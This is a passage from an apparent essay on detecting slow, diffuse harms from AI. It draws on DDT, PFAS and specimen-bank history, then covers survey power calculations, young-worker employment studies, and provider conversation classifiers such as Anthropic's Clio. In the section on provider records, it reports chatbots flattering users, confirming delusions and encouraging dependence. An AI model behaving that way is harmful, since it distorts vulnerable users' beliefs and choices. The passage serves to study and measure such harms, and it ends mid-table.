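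The match in dates could still have been a coincidence. Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey* describes how researchers ruled this out. They fed small amounts of DDT to captive ducks and kestrels, which then laid thinner-shelled eggs than untreated birds, and they found even higher concentrations in wild birds' eggs. But the museum eggs couldn't show how much the thinning had contributed to the peregrines' decline. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, attribute more of the decline to other pesticides, such as dieldrin, which built up to lethal levels in the falcons themselves.

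### PFAS and the search for clean blood

In 1997, 3M asked one of its chemists, Kris Hansen, to check a puzzling result. An outside laboratory was measuring PFOS, one of the company's PFAS, in factory workers' blood, and the Red Cross blood it used for comparison, which came from the general public, seemed to contain PFOS too. According to ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024), Hansen then found PFOS in samples from every blood bank she tried, and her managers suggested that her equipment was contaminated. To prove them wrong, she needed blood without PFOS.

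She found it in old samples and in rural China. *Fluorochemicals in Human Blood*, an internal 3M draft from 1998, lists the results.

| Source of the blood | Collected | Average PFOS (parts per billion) |
|---|---|---|
| American military recruits | 1948–1951 | below 1 |
| Sweden | 1957 | 2.0 |
| Michigan, breast cancer study | 1969–1971 | 33.4 |
| Sweden | 1971 | 1.1 |
| American heart-disease trial | 1976 | 30.9 |
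| Same trial | 1980 | 25.5 |
| Rural China, nutrition study | 1984 | too low to measure |
| American heart-disease trial | 1985 | 30.7 |
| Rural China, nutrition study | 1994 | too low to measure |
| American blood banks | 1998 | 28.6 |

Without the recruits' blood, the American figures would show no clear trend. The rest stay near 30 parts per billion from about 1970 onwards, so someone who began monitoring in 1976 could have mistaken that level for a natural background. Most of the sample sets are tiny (five people from Michigan, three pooled samples from 1980), so moderate changes could easily be missed, but a jump from below 1 to about 30 is hard to attribute to chance. A survey of AI's effects that began after nearly everyone had adopted chatbots could also find no clear trend.

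3M had known some of this for two decades. In the 1970s, two academics found a fluorochemical in human blood and asked 3M whether its stain repellent, Scotchgard, might be the source. According to Hansen's 1998 notes, a 3M scientist told her that he had identified the chemical as PFOS and that company lawyers had urged his laboratory not to admit it. He told ProPublica that he no longer remembered. In the late 1970s, company experiments showed that a daily dose of 4.5 milligrams of PFOS per kilogram of body weight, far more than people normally take in, could kill a monkey within weeks. 3M told the US Environmental Protection Agency about the contaminated blood in 1998 and the press in 2000. 3M dates the finding to the late 1990s and attributes the delay to a lack of measuring tools in the 1970s.

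Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared 39 internal documents from PFAS makers with the published research. They conclude that the industry had several studies showing harm at least 21 years before such findings became public. A lawyer suing DuPont had obtained the documents, so they may not be typical of what the companies wrote. Still, even one dated report can show what a company knew at the time. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* warns that evidence inside AI companies could also stay private for years. If so, a baseline that only the developer can examine is a poor safeguard.

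### How a specimen bank works

Hansen was lucky that the old blood had survived. An environmental specimen bank stores samples on purpose, partly for what the German Environmental Specimen Bank's *Introduction* calls "unanticipated later questions". Germany's bank dates from 1981 and holds more than 500,000 samples, according to the German Environment Agency's *Journeys in time for environmental protection*. It regularly samples 15 types of animals and plants in 14 areas, from city outskirts to national parks. Once a year, 120 students in each of four cities also give blood and urine and report details such as their diet and whether they live in a city. Students aren't typical Germans, but the bank recruits the same kind of person every year, so its figures are comparable over time.

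According to the German Environmental Specimen Bank's *Archive*, staff freeze animal and plant samples immediately above liquid nitrogen, grind them to a uniform powder while still frozen, and divide the powder into portions of about 10 grams. Because the portions are alike, a laboratory can use up one now and leave the others for later. Staff test some portions for known pollutants and store the rest below −150 °C. The environment ministry owns the samples and can give some to outside researchers under set conditions.

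Stored samples become more informative as instruments improve. In *Retrospective Identification of Novel and Legacy Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances*, Dudášová, Berger and colleagues (2025) analyzed stored livers of bream, a freshwater fish, from 1996 to 2020. An earlier study had measured 66 known PFAS in such livers but left much of the PFAS content unidentified. Using instruments that can detect molecules not listed in advance, the team found 78 PFAS, 43 of which were neither on the earlier list nor close relatives of chemicals on it. Twenty-nine of the 78 identifications are tentative.

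Scientists can also use the samples for new purposes. A mussel or a leaf carries traces of DNA from the organisms around it, so *Archived natural DNA samplers reveal four decades of biodiversity change* could track changes in wildlife using samples that specimen banks had kept for pollution research. Some ordinary archives are useful too. *Preserved and Accessible* shows that laboratories can measure PFAS in tissue that hospitals preserved in formalin or paraffin for diagnosis.

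### Text, images and code from before generative AI

The closest counterpart to the museum eggs is work that people produced before generative AI. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive hold copies of web pages, Software Heritage holds public source code, and libraries and publishers hold books and newspapers. Late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, is a reasonable cut-off for most text. Code and images need earlier cut-offs, because GitHub's Copilot had its first outside users in 2021 and the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared in August 2022.

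Part of this material is disappearing as websites close. Some large image datasets, such as LAION-5B, contain only links and captions, so they lose pictures whenever a site deletes them. The age of a page is also getting harder to verify. A live page dated 2019 may contain a paragraph its owner added with a chatbot last week, but a copy archived in 2019 can't.

Studies of excess words already depend on old abstracts, and later analysts could use archives to study other changes. They could check whether people on forums disagree less bluntly than they used to, or whether programmers now make a kind of security mistake that was once rare. Published work contains little evidence, though, of how lonely its authors were or how well they could do arithmetic unaided.

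### Survey waves and test scores

Statistical agencies, universities and school systems hold the main records of loneliness, trust and skill. The OECD's PISA programme, for example, tested 15-year-olds in 81 countries in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release. An analyst could compare later results with these records, but only on questions the original surveys included. If no survey recorded how often teenagers turned to a friend for advice in 2021, researchers cannot go back and collect those answers.

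Raw material is more flexible than scores because analysts can reassess it using new criteria. An analyst with the essays from a 2019 exam could mark them for originality or quality of argument, even if the examiners had marked only grammar and content. Exam boards often destroy scripts once the time for appeals has passed, so this part of the baseline may be disappearing fastest. Keeping a random sample of a few thousand anonymous scripts a year would cost little.

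A baseline needs more than one wave from before ChatGPT, particularly because the pandemic had disrupted both schooling and social life. Suppose a test averaged 500 points in 2018, 494 in 2022 and 488 in 2026. Someone with only the last two results might blame AI for the six-point fall, but scores had already been falling at the same rate. Ratcliffe could check for an earlier trend because he had more than forty years of eggs from before the change.

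### Retired models

The companies that run the most popular chatbots hold the models' weights. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the weights are still at risk if the company fails, and suggests arranging for someone else to take them over.

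Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, describes preservation and access as two responsibilities of research libraries. Anthropic has firmly committed only to preservation. Its *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for continuing and comparative studies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and stopped serving it on its own platforms a year later, so a yearly study that began at launch might not have been able to test it in the second round. As an exception, paying users can still talk to Claude Opus 3 and researchers can request access to it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number served.

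OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but stay available to developers for the time being. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 23 October as the shutdown date for the earliest developer version and describes a user campaign for OpenAI to release the weights. Under OpenAI's general rules, a model that has been shut down no longer accepts requests through the standard developer interface. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a forum user asks the company to publish a policy on what happens to the weights, arguing that much of the behaviour from 2025 that sociologists will want to study took place on GPT-4o. This is a good argument for storing the model, but not necessarily for releasing the weights publicly.

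Models with public weights are easier to save. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes volunteers who keep copies on a file-sharing network, especially of the models most likely to disappear. But weights alone don't reproduce a chatbot, because its replies also depend on hidden instructions, safety filters and memory features, which a company can change without changing the model. If archivists kept dated copies of all these, later analysts could find out when a trait such as flattery appeared, much as Ratcliffe dated the thinning of eggshells.

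### Stored conversations

Stored prompts and outputs could partly make up for a lost model, because they contain what users saw. AI companies hold most of these records and delete many of them to protect privacy. In 2025 OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. That August, Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and otherwise keep its existing 30-day period. These rules can change, and neither company designed them to preserve a representative sample for outside researchers.

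A small archive could be enough to measure a common behavior. If a chatbot takes the user's side too readily in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 conversations, each from a different person, would estimate that share to within about 0.4 percentage points. Researchers could later test the same sample for a trait that nobody had thought of in 2026. Detecting a harm that affects one user in 100,000 would require a far larger archive.

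The German bank suggests a workable design for an archive of AI conversations. People would agree in advance to contribute, a custodian independent of the AI companies would hold the encrypted conversations, and published rules would govern who could use them. People often describe their jobs, illnesses and families in ways that identify them even without their names, so the custodian could run researchers' programs on the data and release only totals. Like donated chat histories, the archive would miss some private conversations, which may be the ones where harm is most likely.

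### Who is still unexposed

Hansen could find blood with low PFOS levels in rural China because 3M's products were uncommon there. Few groups have comparably little exposure to AI. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, but even they are exposed to AI indirectly.

Non-users also differ from users in ways that affect the outcomes. In the NORC survey, adults without a high-school diploma were much more likely to use AI rarely or never. Suppose 30% of non-users and 10% of users have no diploma, and people without one score half a standard deviation lower on some test. Users would then score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average even if AI had no effect. Researchers can adjust for education because surveys record it, but they rarely have a measure of distrust of new technology.

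A region where some AI services are blocked may still be exposed to others. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, but people there use DeepSeek and other Chinese models. Places with little internet access are closer to being unexposed, but they usually also differ in income, schooling and health care. School bans have both problems, since they rarely stop pupils from using chatbots at home, and a school may have banned AI because cheating was already a problem. The date of a ban can still help researchers isolate an effect.

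Researchers may therefore have to compare people with more and less exposure, as Hickey and Anderson did when they compared ospreys with hawks that had taken in less DDT. Groups about to adopt AI offer a better opportunity, because researchers can measure the same people before and after. If a hospital plans to introduce a diagnostic assistant next year, researchers could test its doctors' unaided skills now and repeat the test at a similar hospital with no such plans.

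## Monitoring a population for years

A baseline is useful only if someone repeats the measurement in the same way. Marine scientists have done this along coasts for decades, and their results depend on routine details such as returning to the same place in the same season.

### Fixed sites and a sentinel species

The US Mussel Watch programme has tracked coastal pollution since 1986. It uses mussels and oysters because they stay in one place, filter large volumes of water and retain many of the pollutants in it. Scientists collect them from fixed sites and analyse their tissue for metals, pesticides and industrial chemicals. They sample each site at about the same time of year because mussels lose fat-soluble pollutants when they spawn, so samples taken soon afterwards would make the water look cleaner than it is.

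The species at each site also has to stay the same. No single species lives along the whole coast, so the programme uses mussels in some regions and oysters in others. Oysters accumulate far more zinc than mussels do in the same water. If a team switched from mussels to oysters at one site, the zinc readings there would jump without any new pollution.

Mussel Watch mainly measures exposure, but biologists have also found an effect of pollution in dogwhelks, which are small predatory sea snails. From the 1960s onwards, boat owners used paints containing tributyltin (TBT) to stop animals and weed from growing on hulls. About a decade later, biologists happened to notice that some female sea snails had grown male genitalia, a condition called imposex. As little as 1 nanogram of TBT per litre causes it in some species, according to Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci. Surveys from the 1980s onwards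 found imposex around the world, even far from harbours and shipping lanes.

Dogwhelks were an unusually good sentinel. Few other pollutants cause imposex, so finding it pointed to a likely cause. The condition develops in stages that surveyors can score, and in the last stages it blocks the opening through which the female lays eggs. Young dogwhelks crawl out of their egg capsules instead of drifting away as larvae, so the condition of the snails on a shore reflects the water there.

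Governments still acted slowly. France restricted TBT in 1982 to protect its oyster industry, but a global ban came only between 2003 and 2008. Later monitoring found that molluscs were recovering in some areas, while many harbours and docks remained heavily contaminated.

Nobody had picked dogwhelks in advance as the animals to watch. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci describe a similar surprise with coho salmon, which die at very low concentrations of a chemical that forms from a tyre additive. Zebrafish and fathead minnows, two common laboratory species, are at least a hundred times less sensitive. Anyone choosing a sentinel group for AI has to guess who is most sensitive, and could miss the harm completely if they guess wrong.

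### How many people and how many years

Suppose researchers survey a random sample of people now and a new random sample later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each wave needs

m = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. For a shift of 0.05 standard deviation, that is about 6,300 people per wave.

The formula shows why a sentinel group is worth using despite the risk of choosing the wrong one. Suppose an AI system lowers some score by 0.25 standard deviation in a tenth of the population and has no effect on everyone else. The overall average falls by only 0.025 standard deviation, so a general survey would need about 25,000 people per wave to detect the change, compared with about 250 for a survey of only the affected tenth.

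Some surveys need more people than the formula gives. PISA, for example, picks schools first and then pupils within them, and pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. With 30 pupils per school and a tenth of the variation lying between schools, 6,300 pupils give about as much information as 1,600 unrelated ones.

A bigger problem is that averages move for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession, an epidemic or a change in the wording of a question. If these typically push a year's average up or down by 0.05 standard deviations, two waves will differ by 0.05 or more about half the time even when there is no trend, no matter how many people are interviewed.

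Researchers therefore need many waves, so that they can fit a line through the yearly averages. With n annual surveys, the standard error of the line's slope is

σ / √(n(n² − 1) / 12)

where σ is the yearly noise, meaning how far a typical year's average lies from the line. For 80% power, the true trend has to be about 2.8 times this standard error. If σ is 0.05 standard deviation and the true trend is 0.01 a year, 13 surveys give 77% power and 14 give 85%. The real figures would be slightly lower, because researchers have to estimate σ from the same few surveys.

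Fourteen annual surveys span 13 years. By then the average would have moved by 0.13 standard deviations. In the earlier example of depressive symptoms, that would raise the share of people above the cut-off from 5% to about 6.5%.

AI models change much faster than that. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.1 on its own platforms for only a year. At that rate, people would go through about a dozen generations of models before the trend became detectable, whereas TBT stayed the same molecule throughout the snail surveys. A 13-year trend could therefore show how people had fared while AI spread, but it would be little help in deciding whether this year's model is safer than last year's.

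### What would shorten the wait

The table shows how long it would take to detect the same trend of 0.01 a year with at least 80% power. It assumes that a survey of 1,000 people has total noise of 0.05, and that sampling error causes 40% of the variance and real events cause the rest.

| Design | Noise in each survey | Surveys needed | Years from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year, 1,000 people | 0.05 | 14 | 13 |
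| Every year, 10,000 people | 0.04 | 12 | 11 |
| Every year, noise halved | 0.025 | 9 | 8 |
| Every quarter, 1,000 people | 0.05 | 34 | about 8 |
| Every month, 1,000 people | 0.05 | 70 | about 6 |

Monitoring ten times as many people would shorten the time needed by only two years, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but not the effect of real events.

The apparent advantage of more frequent surveys in the last two rows depends on the noise in each survey being independent of the noise in the one before. A recession can depress answers for a year or more. If all four quarterly surveys in a year share the same disturbance, together they provide little more information than one annual survey of 4,000 people.

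Following the same people over time reduces sampling error with fewer participants. If people's scores in two waves have a correlation of 0.7, researchers can detect a shift of 0.05 with about 1,900 people measured twice, instead of 12,600 people measured once. But panel members grow older, get used to the test and drop out, so researchers would have to keep adding new members to separate these changes from a trend in the population.

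More reliable measures also reduce the number of people a study needs. If only 60% of the variation in a test's scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is random error, detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in the underlying ability takes about 10,500 people per wave. At 90%, it takes about 7,000. Researchers can also choose outcomes that don't change with the news or the season. Mental arithmetic, for example, would be easier to track than mood.

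None of this makes the harm appear sooner. If a loss of skill takes ten years to appear, monthly surveys won't detect it for most of that time.

### Which indicators to track, and in which surveys

Šucha proposes monitoring sustained attention, emotion regulation, social connection, independence in decisions and identity coherence. These five vary a lot in how ready they are for use.

He suggests measuring attention with the Sustained Attention to Response Task. Digits appear on a screen one at a time, and people press a key for every digit except one, usually 3. Someone whose mind has wandered tends to press for the 3 as well. This is probably the best of his indicators because it records what people do instead of what they think of themselves. However, people who respond more slowly make fewer mistakes, so researchers would have to track speed as well as errors. They would also have to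 keep the equipment comparable for years.

For emotion regulation, he chooses the Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate statements about how they handle being upset. Self-ratings may miss a change that affects the whole population. If everyone became worse at calming down, people who compared themselves with their friends might give the same answers as before.

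Social connection has the best existing baseline. Šucha suggests measuring it through the European Social Survey, which has asked people since 2002 how often they meet friends, relatives or colleagues socially. The survey has begun to replace face-to-face interviews with questionnaires that people fill in alone, and they may admit to loneliness more readily without an interviewer. Unless researchers run both methods side by side for a while, they could mistake the effect of the new method for a real rise in loneliness.

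The measure of independent decision-making is the least developed. Šucha proposes only unspecified experimental tasks and questions about how much people rely on algorithms. Reliance is closer to an exposure than an effect, since someone who consults a chatbot every day might decide just as well without it. A better indicator would be how well people make a fixed set of everyday decisions, such as choosing between two loans, without help.

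He picks the Sense of Coherence scale to measure identity coherence. The scale measures whether people find life comprehensible, manageable and meaningful. It seems a poor match for his worry that personalised systems narrow people's sense of who they could be, because a person might find life very manageable when an algorithm makes many of their choices.

Šucha wants PISA, the European Social Survey and national health surveys to carry these measures. This would be much cheaper than setting up a new survey, but it would limit precision and timing. With the equivalent of 1,500 independent respondents in each round, a country's survey could detect a shift of about 0.10 standard deviation between two rounds, twice the size in the first calculation. Pooling countries would help if the effect were similar in all of them.

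His planned three-year pilot could reveal large differences between more and less exposed groups, but it is too short to find a slow trend. With a yearly noise of 0.05, three annual surveys have 80% power to detect a trend only if it is at least about 0.1 standard deviation a year, ten times the trend in the example.

Few surveys yet measure both AI use and the outcomes it might affect. Parikh and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health outcomes, and that nobody had established long-running cohorts to do so. NORC's 2025 survey of American adults asked what they used AI for. In France, 62% of respondents to the 2025 *Baromètre du numérique*, a survey of digital technology use, thought AI put jobs at risk, according to DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). That figure describes opinions about AI and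 doesn't measure exposure to it or harm from it.

Business surveys are further along in measuring AI use. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that about 7,000 firms answered questions about AI in the Banque de France's monthly business survey between late February and early April 2026. Among firms with at least 20 employees, two thirds used generative AI. Researchers can link answers like these to employment records, which cover people who would never fill in a questionnaire.

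Health surveys could similarly add a few questions about AI to those they already ask about sleep, loneliness or depression. Parikh and colleagues suggest that EU digital economy surveys and the World Health Organization's digital health monitoring could also add measures of AI exposure at modest cost.

### Young workers as a sentinel group

Employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so an effect of AI on jobs might show up first among young people. A rejected applicant could not tell that a vacancy had disappeared because of AI, which makes this a diffuse harm if it is happening.

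In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for it in the records of ADP, an American payroll company, using a sample of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups, ranked by how much language models could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

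Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. These totals alone would have shown at most a mild slowdown, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of the sample.

Earlier versions of the paper also show why the method has to stay the same. Their headline figures were 13% and then 16%, from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. The 19% comes from the simpler calculation above, which gave 15% for July 2025. The gap therefore widened by four percentage points over the following eleven months, and comparing the headline figures would give the wrong rate. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the team promises to update its main results monthly.

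Imposex pointed to TBT, but a fall in youth employment can have many causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. One rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates made almost no difference to their results. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, estimates from US Census Bureau data that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment through mid-2025. Tucker also found that some measures of early-career hiring dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out.

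Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be particularly good at the work that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

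The 19% may not apply to the whole country either. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, with a confidence interval from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also contains few very small firms, so young people who moved to such firms would mostly disappear from its data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early warnings, not as estimates of what AI caused.

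*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) reports that, between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed. Their departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% and 6% respectively.

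A large drop in hiring can leave headcount almost unchanged for a while if departures also fall. Suppose exposed occupations have 1,000 young employees, and 300 join and 300 leave each year. If hires fall by 28% to 216 and departures fall by 23% to 231, the group shrinks by only 15 people a year, or 1.5%. The American team also found that departures had declined, but not by enough to make up for the lost hires.

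The two studies also cover different people. The 19% figure is for young employees in certain occupations, while the French headcount includes all employees at certain firms. The studies broadly agree on total employment, since neither finds widespread job losses. Another difference is that the French hiring figures cover only permanent contracts, so a shift towards temporary ones would look like a fall in hiring.

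Statistics Canada was more sceptical. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the agency found young people may be struggling to find work, but not necessarily because of AI. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That suggests a general slump, but AI could still have made it worse in exposed jobs. In France, hiring also fell in the least exposed occupations, and the evidence for an AI effect comes from the difference between that decline and the one in more exposed occupations.

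Evidence from other countries is inconclusive. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study that attributes part of the difficulty young people have in finding work to generative AI. DG Trésor, the French treasury, still considers AI's net effect on total employment uncertain. Together, the studies make it fairly credible that hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI has slowed in the United States and France, but how much of the slowdown AI caused is much less clear. Young workers are still useful as a sentinel group, because a slowdown in their hiring gives researchers something specific to investigate while total employment looks normal.

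### False alarms

A programme that tracks five indicators in four age groups makes 20 comparisons every time it reports. At the 5% significance level, each has a 5% chance of a false alarm even if nothing has changed. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Related indicators tend to move together, which usually lowers this figure, but repeating the tests every year raises it again.

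The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. Researchers divide the 5% by the number of comparisons and count a result as significant only if its p-value is below this stricter limit, here 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a report at 5% or less, whether or not the indicators are related. But it makes real changes harder to detect. To keep 80% power for a shift of 0.05 standard deviation, each wave would need about 12,000 people instead of 6,300.

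The main analysis in the American payroll study compares four groups of occupations with the least exposed group, separately for six age groups, which makes 24 comparisons. Before any adjustments, four of them are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Two are losses among 22- to 25-year-olds, one is a loss among 26- to 30-year-olds, and one is a gain among people in their forties. With the Bonferroni correction, only the two losses among the youngest workers remain significant.

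The correction accounts only for chance. The 9-point gap that remains among the youngest workers after adjusting for education isn't statistically significant even at the usual 5% level.

Researchers can also treat a first alarm as tentative and test it against later data. The gap for young Americans has passed such a test, because it kept widening after the team first reported it in August 2025. A random fluctuation would more likely have shrunk, although a lasting cause other than AI could also have widened the gap.

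## Provider usage records and incident reports

A population survey can take more than a decade to detect a slow trend. AI companies already store people's conversations with chatbots, and public databases already collect reports of harm. Either source of evidence can reveal a sudden problem within days, but both are poor at detecting slow ones.

### From conversations to counts

No company can have people read millions of chats a day, and most users wouldn't want it to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system of the same name, which has the company's model, Claude, read a sample of conversations instead. Claude notes a few attributes of each one, such as its language and what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts see the summaries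 and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the broad categories with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation, and Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts using Claude to write search-engine spam.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how an attacker could extract private information from Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. A pattern that occurs in one in 100,000 conversations would appear in only about ten conversations in a sample of a million, so analysts would not see it.

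Companies use classifiers to measure harms they already suspect. A classifier is a model that labels each conversation by a fixed criterion, such as whether the user seems lonely. The company then publishes the share of conversations that meet the criterion.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran 25 classifiers on more than three million conversations, alongside OpenAI's trial with MIT. Five tested for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence. The other twenty tested for specific details, such as ChatGPT calling the user by a pet name, and ran only if the result from a related broad classifier was positive.

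OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them rarely or never. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. The paper warns that platform averages may not show effects on such a small group.

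Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users for three months. Most people's emotional use stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose. The records couldn't show whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the rise. The falls are also hard to interpret, because people entered the study by being among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day. Many may have entered during a period of unusually heavy use and then returned to their normal level.

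OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who showed signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment. The last column of this table applies those rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, a figure from about the same time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
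| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. They also don't measure harm from ChatGPT, since many people in any group of 800 million would be in crisis even if they didn't use it.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs or lead to judgements and actions that don't fit the user's own values. Examples include Claude confirming a delusion, or writing every message in a romance for a user who sends them word for word. A small model first screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely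 technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and appeared in less than 1% of those about software development.

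Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New models came out around then, but the people giving ratings may also have changed. If a better model makes fewer coding mistakes, for instance, fewer programmers will complain, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample. Users rated conversations with this potential more positively than average, so a company that monitored only user satisfaction would have missed the problem.

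OpenAI has since reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant. That result comes from tests of the model's replies, so it doesn't show whether fewer users are in distress.

### Why most flags can be false

When a harm is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time. Suppose 0.1% of a million conversations are harmful. A classifier has a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes 99% of harmless conversations, and it catches 90% of harmful ones. It flags

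0.90 × 1,000 = 900 harmful conversations

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 harmless conversations

Only 8% of the flags are correct. If the company published the share of conversations flagged, it would report a rate of 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. If the harm became twice as common, the flagged share would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, which would be easy to miss.

The formula that corrects for errors in AI-text detectors works here too:

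α = (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001

But the company has to know the classifier's false positive rate almost exactly. If the classifier flags 1% of harmless conversations but the company believes it flags 0.9%, the formula gives a harm rate of 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the company believes it flags 1.1%, the formula gives a negative harm rate.

A better check is for people to read a random sample of flagged conversations. Among 1,000 flags, they would find about 83 harmful conversations, enough to estimate the number of correct flags to within about 20%. However, they would have to read the private conversations that these systems are supposed to keep people from seeing. Companies could ask some users for permission, but those who agree may not be typical.

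The classifiers in the published studies must be more specific than the one in this example. Anthropic's classifier rated only 0.076% of conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, so its false positives can't exceed 0.076% of conversations. Even so, if it wrongly flagged just 0.04% of conversations, more than half of its flags would be false. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating on the four-level scale. That is a lenient test for a rare category, because moderate cases wrongly rated as severe still count as agreement.

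OpenAI makes the same point about rare diseases, where a good test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that small differences in method can change its figures considerably and that future figures may not be comparable with current ones. A fall from 0.15% to 0.10% could therefore reflect a new definition rather than a real decline.

### What happens after the chat

Conversation logs rarely record what users do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues searched for users who had acted on a false belief or regretted following Claude's advice. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or otherwise distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who left a partner on Claude's advice would be counted only if they returned to the same conversation and mentioned it.

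For privacy reasons, the study also looked at each conversation separately. If a person asked for help with one small decision a day and gradually stopped deciding anything alone, the analysis would treat this as hundreds of unrelated chats. Phang and colleagues did link conversations by user, and matched the classifier results of about 400 people to their survey answers. People who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. Repeating such a survey every few months would show how people's lives were changing, though it would miss anyone who had stopped using ChatGPT or ignored the invitation.

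Companies also choose which results to publish, as 3M did with its blood tests.

### Why incident counts rise

Public incident databases don't depend on a company's cooperation. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect mostly news reports about harm involving AI. Their counts have risen, but that could be because more people use AI, each use does more harm, or journalists report a larger share of the harm.

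An invented example shows how these get mixed up.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 300 million |
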